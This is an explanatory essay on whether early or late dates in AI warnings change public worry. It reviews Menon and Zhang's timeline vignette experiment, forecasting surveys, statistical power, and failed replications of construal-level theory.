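# Short and long AI timelines as message framings, and their effect on perceived risk

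## What a timeline framing is and how its effect is measured

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often transformative AI, which is AI able to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Studies define it differently, so a date means little without the exact wording of the milestone. Timeline framing means presenting the same AI risk with an early or a late date for reaching the milestone. A short-timeline message puts transformative AI only a few years away.

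Suppose one leaflet says, "AI able to do nearly all human work will probably arrive around 2029, and nobody yet knows how to keep it under control." A second leaflet is identical except that the year is 2060. Which leaflet leaves its readers more concerned?

The 2029 leaflet may make the risk seem greater than the 2060 leaflet does, because a danger three years off feels urgent. This prediction rests on psychological distance, which is how far an event feels from oneself. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways an event can be distant, which are in time, space, social connection and likelihood. According to construal-level theory, people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones, so a reader of the 2029 leaflet should picture their own job and children, while a reader of the 2060 leaflet should picture "society".

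The rival answer is that the early date provokes disbelief. Every reader has a prior, the probability they gave the claim before hearing it. Someone who thought AI of this kind almost impossible before 2040 may conclude from the 2029 leaflet that its publisher is ill-informed or exaggerating. The date then lowers source credibility (how informed and honest the audience thinks the speaker is), and readers may doubt the rest of the warning too. Likelihood is one of the four kinds of distance, so an early date can make the danger seem closer in time but more distant in probability.

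### An early technology, an early harm, a present harm

People call AI danger "near" in three senses, and the evidence for one does not apply to the others. A warning can give an early date for the technology, as the leaflet does, or for a harm, such as a disaster caused by AI before 2031. It can also describe a harm already under way, such as fraud with cloned voices.

A writer can change a technology date or a harm date without changing the subject of the message, but a present harm has no date that can be changed this way. If a message moved voice-cloning fraud to 2060, it could no longer cite actual victims and police reports, and it would become a prediction about some other fraud. An experiment that compares a present harm with a future catastrophe therefore varies the kind of harm, its size and the type of evidence as well as its nearness. It cannot isolate the effect of time, though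 the comparison can help a campaigner choose between two leaflets.

Giving a date for the technology also leaves open when any harm would occur. A reader may accept that transformative AI will arrive in 2029 and still assume that serious harm will come decades later, or never.

### How a randomized message test works

The easy way to study a warning's effect is to question an audience before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such a survey from a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. The subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Attendees chose to be there, and a change in their answers could come from the speaker, the discussion or being asked the questions a second time. The survey also cannot show how the same audience would have answered after a different talk.

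A randomized test provides that missing comparison. Researchers recruit a sample and randomly assign what each person reads. In a large sample, the groups will be much alike in age, politics and prior beliefs, so a later difference between them must come from the text or from chance. Researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

The measured effect depends on what the comparison group reads. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, separates passive controls, who receive no information, from active controls, who receive different information. Comparing leaflet readers with a passive control group measures the effect of the whole leaflet, so isolating the effect of the date requires comparing the 2029 and 2060 leaflets with each other. Anil Menon and BaoBao Zhang made both kinds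 of comparison in an experiment with the dates 2026, 2030 and 2060, summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

The versions must differ only in the date, and readers must actually read them. To test whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions of it, for example, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited published articles into pairs with the same content and different wording. Readers took a comprehension test after each article, and the researchers dropped anyone with fewer than seven of nine answers right, which left 815 of 900 responses. The exclusions removed 38 readers of one version of the articles on language models and 25 readers of the other, so the groups no longer match quite as well.

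Even a one-word edit can change more than one belief. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) gives examples of this problem from political science, where it is called information equivalence. When a researcher varies the race on a CV, for instance, readers also draw conclusions about social class. A reader of the 2029 leaflet may likewise infer that the AI is more powerful, or that the publisher has something to sell. Researchers could ask about these other beliefs, but in most conjoint experiments they do not, perhaps because they fear the extra questions would change the answers to the main ones.

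Readers then answer a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the message changed what it was meant to change. For a timeline framing, they report when they now expect the technology to arrive or how distant it feels. Without this check, a finding of no effect is hard to interpret, because readers may have overlooked the year or not believed it.

One outcome researchers measure is perceived risk, which is how likely and how bad a person judges a harm to be. Worry needs a separate question, because a person can think a disaster is probable without worrying about it. Researchers may also ask about support for policies and trust in the speaker, and some record actions such as signing a petition.

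Because these scales differ, researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD). They divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are. Suppose 400 people read each leaflet and rate their worry from 0 to 10. The 2029 group averages 5.4 and the 2060 group 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. The effect is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 SD, which researchers usually call small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the 2029 leaflet is more worried than a randomly chosen reader of the 2060 leaflet about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the date had no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.34 SD. With only 100 readers per leaflet, it would run from −0.08 to 0.48 SD, which includes zero, so the researchers could not rule out that the date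 had no effect.

The outcomes need separate measures because a change in how close an issue feels can be a poor guide to how far opinion shifts. Ashkinaze and colleagues had people write stories, with an AI's help, about their own lives under some policy failure, and compared them with people who read an expert's story on the same issue. Writing a story made cuts to science funding feel closer by 0.36 SD (interval 0.22 to 0.49) but shifted attitudes to funding by only 0.16 SD (0.00 to 0.32). When the topic was attacks on satellites, writing increased felt closeness by almost the same amount, 0.38 SD, but shifted attitudes by 0.54 SD.

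Attitudes don't reliably predict action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI models argued for various causes. The conversations led people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but there was no evidence of a correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behavior.

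A researcher who has measured both the believed date and the worry can also estimate how much worry changes with each year's shift in the believed date. In Balla-Elliott's account, the message is assigned at random and shifts the belief, which in turn shifts the outcome. If readers of the 2029 leaflet expect the technology four years sooner than readers of the 2060 leaflet, and their worry is 0.4 points higher, the standard estimate is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1 points per year sooner. This estimate holds only if the date in the message affects worry solely through the believed date, which the side inferences make doubtful.

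The estimate also gives more weight to people whose beliefs moved more. They tend to have weak priors because they never had much reason to look into the question. People for whom the answer matters have often looked into it already, so their beliefs move less, though a change of belief would affect them more. When Balla-Elliott reanalyzed six published studies with a method that corrects for this weighting, the average effect was larger in five and more than twice as large in two.

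### The pattern each prediction implies

The two predictions differ on whether worry goes up, and on other outcomes too. A third possibility is that the date has no effect. The table compares readers of the early version with readers of the late version.

| Prediction | Does the believed date move? | Does worry move? | Does trust in the speaker fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Yes, earlier | Yes, up | No |
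| Disbelief | Little or not at all | No, or down | Yes |
| No effect | No | No | No |

Measuring worry alone cannot distinguish disbelief from no effect, because worry may stay the same in both cases. The two differ in the trust column, so a study that doesn't ask whether readers trust the speaker cannot confirm the disbelief account, even if disbelief would explain its results. Readers may also accept the earlier date without becoming more worried, which would be stronger evidence against the urgency prediction than disbelief in the date would be.

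A study can also find no effect by accident, if it has too few readers or a text too dull to finish. To guard against this, Hou and colleagues had an extra group, 97 people in the final sample, read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. If even those articles had changed nothing, finding no effect from the subtler edits would mean little. Readers came away with a darker view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers expressed the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. These favored a change by about 147,000 to 1 for the view of society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. For the human-sounding wording, they favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes once the researchers pooled their two technologies.

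That safeguard also has limits. The danger articles were tested only with a before-and-after comparison, and the safety-testing questions differed between the two rounds, so the change in questions may explain part of that shift. Readers' expectations about AI replacing human workers also stayed roughly the same, which suggests that a text can alarm people about AI in general without changing a particular belief.

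An average effect of zero may also hide opposite effects on different readers. If the early date raises worry by 0.3 SD in half the readers and lowers it by 0.3 SD in the other half, the mean does not change, even though each prediction is correct for half the readers. To detect this, researchers need to record each reader's expected date before the message, then compare readers who expected an early date with those who expected a late one.

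### What counts as early in 2026

Whether a date seems early depends on what people already expect. One source on current expectations is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

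One of its milestones is artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

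The "if" matters to anyone quoting 2050 in a leaflet, because someone who held exactly the expert medians would also see a one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, and so would reach even odds of AGI only in the late 2050s. The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as what will exist. *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this objection to how an earlier panel question was read. The panel's team corrected its wording and maintained that the main findings stood.

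Forecasts are earlier for a narrower milestone. Asked when AI will succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. A warning that gave 2029 as the date for this ability would be eight years earlier than the public's median forecast and one year later than the superforecasters'. Almost any expert would consider 2029 early for AGI as the panel defines it.

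The panel has also forecast when AI might cause major harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 and the public at 35. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2035. That is well before their dates for AGI, because the causes they named most often, cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, don't require a machine that outperforms professionals at everything.

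The same survey suggests that an early date can reasonably raise perceived risk without making anything feel closer. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10 percent if progress by 2030 is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk is higher because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Someone who becomes more worried after reading "2029" in a leaflet may be reasoning the same way.

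None of these dates is a fixed standard, and recent ones have tended to be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In the panel's survey, members of the public predicted that AI would manage three-hour software tasks at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

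## The experiment that told Americans 2026, 2030 or 2060

Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, both political scientists, ran an experiment much like the one with the two leaflets. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 U.S. adults and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read a vignette, a short text written for the survey, which gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the date for AI that could take people's jobs. The control group received no timeline. *The Journal of Politics* published the results in 2025 under the title *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*

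UC Merced's news release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) outlines what the three groups read. In every version, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace human workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The texts also described the rapid development of generative models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Menon and Zhang call the technology "transformative AI" and, in comments on the results, "human-level AI".

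It isn't entirely clear whether the vignettes gave a date for the technology or for the job losses it would cause. In the abstract that UC Merced posted, Menon and Zhang describe a timeline for job loss, but in the news release, the given year is when job-threatening AI arrives. Many respondents may not have noticed a difference, but it affects how to interpret their answers. A nurse could accept that a machine able to do nursing will exist in 2026 and still expect hospitals to take twenty years to adopt it.

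After the vignette, people answered questions on at least eight outcomes. They estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), job retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research. The published descriptions include no question about how distant the technology felt or how much people trusted the experts.

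According to a ScienceBlog news article about the study, *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, Menon and Zhang expected shorter timelines to increase demand for retraining and a basic income. They drew on construal-level theory, which supports this expectation because a nearer danger should be easier to picture.

### Automation dates

UC Merced reports that shorter timelines in the vignette did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses. People who had read about the new AI models predicted automation slightly sooner.

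This question was the closest thing the study had to a manipulation check. The earliest and latest vignettes were 34 years apart, so if readers had accepted the year they were given, the groups' answers would have differed greatly. That gap did not appear, so the experiment can show the effect of being told an early date but not the effect of believing one. Balla-Elliott's approach of dividing the change in worry by the change in believed date would not help, because the divisor would be close to zero and the result very unstable.

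One possible reason is that people didn't believe the date. Another is that they accepted it for the technology but thought their employers would be slow to use it, as in the nurse's case. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that economists and AI specialists disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. A date may not settle the question for a teacher reading a few paragraphs in a survey either.

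In an older survey report, published in 2019 by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that Americans did not expect labor market disruption to increase with time. People who think this way would expect about the same amount of disruption whether AI arrived in 2026 or 2060.

Menon and Zhang's conclusion that Americans' beliefs about automation are hard to change is probably too broad, because a different kind of message has changed related beliefs. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany. Most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. A randomly chosen group then received scientific information on automation's likely effects on the labor market, and their concerns fell. This information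 was about the consequences of automation, whereas Menon and Zhang varied the date they gave for it.

### Worry about job loss

The published accounts conflict on whether an early date raised worry. Menon and Zhang write in the abstract that shorter timelines "generally" did not increase concern about job loss. The UC Merced release first states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. It later states that people given an imminent date were not significantly more alarmed than people given a distant one, and that only the 2060 vignette significantly raised worry.

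The abstract deserves more weight because it is the researchers' own summary of their tests. But the statements are compatible if "slightly more anxious" refers to a difference from the control group that was too small to be statistically significant. A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Neither the abstract nor the release gives the size of any effect.

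Readers in the three vignette groups combined were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, though UC Merced describes the increase as modest. The difference reflects the whole vignette rather than the year it gave, so it supports warning people about AI and jobs if the aim is to raise concern, but it doesn't favor any particular date.

### Support for policies

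Shorter timelines did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for job retraining. The three vignettes combined had no effect on policy preferences either, even though they raised concern.

Zhang had studied this subject before, including in a doctoral essay on how expert forecasts of automation affect what Americans want from government. Three of her earlier experiments, which the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarizes, had similar results. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it, nor did it reduce their opposition to globalization. Menon and Zhang also cite other research showing that making risks feel closer does not necessarily raise support for policies against them.

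Support may have had little room to rise if it was already high. In the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, the general public favored a job guarantee and a universal basic income as well as targeted programs such as retraining. That survey came two years after the experiment, so it is only weak evidence of what people thought in March 2024.

### How small an effect the study could detect

Power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Readers can roughly estimate it from the number of participants.

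Divided equally, 2,440 people make four groups of 610. The difference between two groups' averages then has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of √(1/610 + 1/610), or about 0.057 standard deviations (SD). The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.11 SD, to be significant. For an 80 percent chance of reaching this threshold, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.16 SD. Comparing all 1,830 vignette readers with the 610 controls is more sensitive, with a standard error of 0.047 SD and an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 SD.

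| True effect | Chance of detection, one group of 610 against another | Chance of detection, all three vignettes against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 14% | 19% |
| 0.10 SD | 42% | 57% |
| 0.16 SD | 80% | 93% |
| 0.20 SD | 94% | 99% |

These figures are for simple comparisons of averages. Adjusting for characteristics such as age and party, as many survey researchers do, could make the study somewhat more sensitive.

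The experiment is good evidence against a large effect. If the 2026 vignette had raised worry by 0.3 SD more than the 2060 vignette, a study of this size would almost certainly have detected the difference, but it would probably have missed a difference of 0.05 or 0.10 SD.

One should also expect a small effect from changing a single year in a short text. Even writing a whole story about cuts to science funding moved attitudes only slightly in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study. Menon and Zhang would have needed about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 6,300 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD. An effect of that size would be unnoticeable in a conversation with one person, but it might matter to a campaign that reaches millions of readers and can print either date at the same cost.

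The policy results are even harder to interpret. Suppose the vignettes raised concern by 0.10 SD, and each 1 SD increase in concern raises support for retraining by 0.3 SD. Support would then rise by only 0.03 SD, and even the combined comparison would detect an effect that small about one time in ten. The results therefore can't rule out that concern influences policy views, but they do suggest that a short text about AI and jobs won't shift those views by much.

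### Why only the 2060 message raised worry

Only the 2060 vignette raised worry significantly, although the urgency prediction was that the 2026 vignette would raise it the most. The result is more surprising if the question was about job loss within the next decade, as ScienceBlog reports. The 2060 vignette put the technology 36 years away, so anyone who took it literally had little reason to worry more about the next ten years.

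Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. On this account, readers of the 2026 vignette dismissed the date and much of the warning, while readers of the 2060 vignette accepted that machines would eventually replace teachers and legal clerks, and some then reasoned that job losses would start well before 2060.

They did not test this explanation, and they list the credibility of expert forecasts among the things their design left out. Other surveys from around that time give the explanation mixed support. The most favorable evidence comes from a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Respondents forecast when human-level AI and the full automation of labor would arrive. The headline date, 2047, is 13 years before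 the latest vignette date and 21 years after the earliest, so a reader who had seen such forecasts in the news had reason to find 2060 more plausible than 2026.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether the public would have found 2026 believable. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), 1,026 Swedish adults surveyed between June and October 2024, soon after the experiment, placed AGI more than 20 years away, which would make 2026 hard to believe. Americans seem to have expected it much sooner. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), U.S. adults surveyed in 2023 expected the first AGI in two years, and the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence in five. Even before ChatGPT, the public in the GovAI survey gave a 54 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years.

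These American answers are evidence, though perhaps weak evidence, against the idea that 2026 sounded absurd. People who expect AGI three years before human-level AI probably don't have a firm idea of what either term means. Writing "2" in a box about AGI is also much easier than accepting that a machine will be able to replace the teachers at the local school in two years. The claim in the vignettes was closer to the one about teachers.

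Chance could also explain the result. Comparing three vignettes with the control group on eight outcomes takes 24 tests. Even if no vignette had any effect, we would expect about one significant result. The chance of at least one would be 71 percent if the tests were independent. The true figure is lower because the tests share a control group and people who worry more probably answer several questions differently. It is still high enough that one surprising result among many is weak evidence unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

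Concern rose across the combined groups, which makes it less likely that the vignettes had no effect. More plausibly, all three raised worry by about the same small amount and only one happened to reach statistical significance. If each had a true effect of 0.10 SD, exactly one of the three would be significant in about a quarter of such experiments, and that one would be as likely to be 2026 as 2060.

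The reported findings about worry could all be true at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, compared with the control group, worry was 0.09 SD higher in the 2026 group, 0.09 in the 2030 group and 0.13 in the 2060 group. Only the 2060 figure passes the 0.11 SD threshold for a single group, but the average of the three, 0.10, passes the 0.09 threshold for the combined comparison. People given early dates would be "slightly more anxious" than the controls, as the release puts it. But the difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups would be 0.04 SD, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.15, so there would be no good evidence that the dates differed in their effect.

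ScienceBlog's claim that the 2060 vignette produced more worry than the 2026 vignette therefore needs caution. The university reports only that the 2060 vignette had a significant effect and the others did not. That does not establish a difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups, which would require comparing them directly. Neither the abstract nor the release reports that the 2060 group was more worried in such a comparison.

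Chance therefore seems at least as good an explanation as credibility, and it requires fewer assumptions. A new experiment could distinguish the two by asking readers how much they trust the experts and, before the vignette, when they expect AI to arrive. Arntz and colleagues found that prior beliefs about the future of work affected how people responded to information on automation. Menon and Zhang asked for automation dates only after the vignettes, which could have influenced the answers, so they can't safely use those dates to check whether different readers reacted in opposite ways.

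### What the results may not apply to

The vignettes warned about unemployment. Many adults can't lose a job themselves, because they have retired or don't work for pay. People have also long heard predictions that machines will take jobs, and many have a settled view of their own job's prospects. Fewer have thought about whether AI could cause human extinction, so their views on that are probably less settled, and a date might have more effect in a warning about catastrophe. It might also have less, if readers think the catastrophe is so unlikely that its timing doesn't interest them. Menon and Zhang's data don't show which is right.

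The sample represents the general American public. A machine learning researcher who reads "2026" can compare it with their own experience of how models are improving, and may already have a forecast and reasons for it. Such a reader could be harder to persuade or quicker to judge the author by the date, and an experiment on the public does not show which.

Each participant also read only one vignette, once, and it attributed the prediction to experts in general. Outside a survey, people hear about AI repeatedly, from speakers they already trust or distrust. The researchers acknowledge that a single survey cannot track changes in individuals, so it is odd that they also call the public's expectations "remarkably stable". They observed only that a short text did not change those expectations much. According to ScienceBlog, they suggest that future studies question the same people several times,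 or ask about particular AI systems instead of abstract forecasts.

The survey is also more than two and a half years old, and AI has become much more capable since then. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), a May poll of 1,000 U.S. adults, found that 68 percent agreed that AI will cause widespread job losses for American workers in the next ten years. Park's Pew Research Center report, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), found that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern is rising among young adults.

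It is hard to say how this would change the result. Readers who have watched AI improve may find an early date easier to believe, which would reduce any credibility problem. They may also be worried already, in which case they would learn little from a vignette about experts and job losses. Repeating the experiment with the original years would not show which effect is stronger, because 2026 is no longer a forecast. To keep the same distances of two, six and 36 years, vignettes written now would have to use 2028, 2032 and 2062.

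## Whether distance in time makes a risk abstract

The urgency prediction depends on construal-level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope first tested in 1998 and developed in papers from 2003 and 2010. A construal is the way a person pictures something. An abstract construal keeps the central features and purpose but leaves out incidental detail, which a concrete construal includes. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a slice of pie, which someone can think of as a dessert or as a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust.

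According to the theory, people think more abstractly about distant things because general descriptions stay useful across more times and places. Soderberg and colleagues give the example that a request to "play some music" works almost anywhere, while "play a CD" works only where people own CDs. Similarly, someone thinking about AI in 2060 can't know which companies or products will exist then, but can still think about machines that nobody controls.

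Liberman and Trope expect all four kinds of distance to make thinking more abstract, because people judge each kind relative to themselves, here and now.

### The Behavior Identification Form

Researchers usually measure abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a list of 25 everyday actions. For each action, people choose between a description of how it is done and a description of why. For "locking a door", the options are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of "why" descriptions they choose.

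In the 1998 experiment, 32 people completed 19 of the items while imagining doing these things either tomorrow or next year. The next-year group chose more of the abstract descriptions. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, calculate this difference as 0.92 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 1.66, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026). Liberman and Trope also asked people to describe seven activities in their own words. For example, according to *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats*, people more often described moving into a new apartment as "starting a new life" when it was a year away and as "packing and moving boxes" when it was tomorrow.

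### Two opposite predictions for AI risk

The simpler prediction is that an early date makes the danger concrete. Concluding that it also makes readers worry more requires the plausible but separate assumption that concrete dangers are more frightening than abstract ones.

Liberman and Trope treat how desirable an outcome is as a central feature and how feasible it is as a secondary one, so distance in time should shift attention from feasibility to desirability. In a gamble, that means from the odds to the stakes. *Temporal Distance Reduces the Attractiveness of P-bets Compared to $-bets*, by Savadori and Mittone, describes a 2002 study in which Sagristano, Trope and Liberman tested this. People rated 20 gambles and said how much they would hypothetically pay to play each one, either soon or in the distant future. Distance made gambles with a small chance of a large prize more attractive,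 and those with a large chance of a small prize less attractive.

Human extinction resembles the long shot because its stakes are enormous and most people think it unlikely, so a late date could lead people to give it more weight. Losing one's job is more likely and less terrible, so a late date should lead them to give it less weight.

In a toy model of the theory, with invented numbers, a reader rates a danger from 0 to 10 for badness (*S*) and for likelihood (*P*), and their concern is *aS* + *bP*. When the danger is near, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6. According to the theory, distance shifts weight from likelihood to badness, so when the danger is distant, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3.

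| Danger | Badness | Likelihood | Concern if near | Concern if distant: stakes gain weight, odds lose it | Concern if distant: odds lose weight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Losing one's job | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

Savadori and Mittone tested the theory against a different explanation of the gambling results, shown in the last column. They offered 84 students in Trento a choice between a 60 percent chance of €14 and a 2 percent chance of €400, for real money. More students chose the €400 bet if they would play in a month than if they would play that day. In a second experiment with 200 students, a delay of two weeks made no significant difference, but with a delay of six months a majority preferred the bet with the lower chance of winning.

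The shift is real, at least for these bets, but the follow-up experiments don't fit the theory's explanation very well. Delay made people feel less positive about the likely win and less impressed by its 60 percent odds, but it did not make the €400 prize look any better. Making the odds more prominent tended to shrink the effect of delay, while making the prize more prominent did not change it. Savadori and Mittone conclude that delay dulls people's feelings about the likelier win, which reduces the influence of the odds without increasing that of the stakes.

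If that also holds for dangers, a late date would reduce concern about extinction, but less than it reduces concern about likelier harms. Whether the finding extends to dangers is uncertain, because the bets offered only gains and the longest delay was six months. A 1973 experiment that Savadori and Mittone cite found the reverse, with people preferring the safer bet when they had to wait a week.

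Even without that uncertainty, the theory doesn't firmly predict how a reader who doubts the date will respond, because it doesn't specify how much nearer a risk must be to offset a given drop in its probability. Almost any result of a timeline experiment would therefore be compatible with it. For instance, the stakes account could be used to explain the 2060 result in Menon and Zhang's experiment, although their vignettes were about unemployment and the account predicts more worry about a distant risk only among people who rate the harm's severity higher than its likelihood.

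### What larger samples found

The evidence that distance makes thinking abstract looked strong for years. Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found a medium-sized effect, both on abstraction and on the judgments and behavior it is supposed to influence. For distance in time, they estimated the effect on abstraction at about 0.50 SD.

Most of those experiments were small. Calderon and colleagues found that the median sample in research on distance and abstraction was 70 people. With 35 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.24 standard deviations (SD), so only a difference of at least 0.47 SD would be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1 SD, every significant result in the predicted direction from a study of that size would exaggerate it more than fourfold. If experiments without significant results stay unpublished,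 an average of the published ones will also exaggerate the effect.

There are clear signs of publication bias in this research. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, lists earlier experiments that varied distance and used the Behavior Identification Form. Four of them, with between 26 and 68 participants each, found effects of 0.54 to 0.88 SD. The largest experiment on the list, with 897 participants, found an effect of 0.18 SD in the opposite direction and was never published. In 2024, Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the 2015 meta-analysis with newer corrections for publication bias. Calderon and colleagues report that the corrected effect on abstraction was close to zero, and that the literature contains far more positive results than studies of that size should produce.

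The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reached a similar conclusion from 3,970 test results in 200 articles. In *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (Replication Index), he predicted that a large replication then being planned would find effects below 0.2 standard deviations.

Calderon and colleagues ran that replication. Peer reviewers examined the plan before data collection, and 78 laboratories then tested 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions between July 2023 and October 2024. Each person took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance. The experiments on time and space closely followed earlier studies. The team found no suitable study to repeat for social distance or likelihood, so it adapted the same designs.

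| Kind of distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect on abstraction (SD) | New effect on abstraction (SD, with 95% interval) | Effect on felt distance (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow, next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.98 |
| Space | Home city, faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 1.22 |
| Social | Similar person, dissimilar person | None | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 1.58 |
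| Likelihood | 95% chance, 5% chance | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 1.98 |

The effect of time was in the predicted direction but less than a tenth of the size originally reported. People imagining next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people imagining tomorrow. Five items moved clearly in the predicted direction and five clearly in the opposite one. Yet next year felt almost a full standard deviation further away than tomorrow. A message can evidently change how distant something feels while hardly changing how abstractly people describe it.

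The result for social distance seems to contradict the theory, since people described a dissimilar person's actions more concretely. The cause was a flaw in the form, whose abstract descriptions tend to be more pleasant than its concrete ones. For example, "preventing tooth decay" sounds better than "moving a brush around in one's mouth". Separate raters judged the abstract descriptions more pleasant by 0.75 SD on average. People gave the more pleasant description to the person who resembled them, and once the researchers controlled for pleasantness, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006 SD. The same correction raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12 SD (0.06 to 0.19).

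Other replications suggest that the problem extends beyond one questionnaire. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports attempts to replicate 20 randomly selected studies of the theory, using samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate. An earlier dispute was over whether people judge distant wrongdoing more harshly. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes four large experiments that found no systematic effect of distance in time.

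### The dispute over the replication

Defenders of the theory have replied in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the study's language, and that some translations lost the original meaning. They also describe the manipulations of distance as confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness. Their reanalysis of some of the data and their new replication both showed an effect of time on abstraction.

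They also reasonably object to the manipulation checks. Each participant answered the check for an experiment they had not taken part in. For the time check, participants reported how distant "tomorrow" or "next year" feels in general, so the 0.98 SD figure doesn't show how distant painting a room felt to people who had just imagined doing it.

The replication's own results are relevant to several of the other objections. In the time experiment, 21.5 percent of participants could not correctly say when the actions would take place. Without them the estimate is still 0.08 SD, though its interval now just includes zero (−0.004 to 0.17). Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that the effects differed by country or language, or between laboratory and online sessions. The effects were also no larger in laboratories where the manipulation felt stronger. A large effect hidden by bad translations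 or weak manipulations should have appeared in at least some of the laboratories without those problems, but the results varied between laboratories no more than would be expected by chance.

These checks are incomplete. A participant can remember "next year" and still click through 19 items without imagining anything, and comparing languages does not separate native from non-native speakers within a laboratory.

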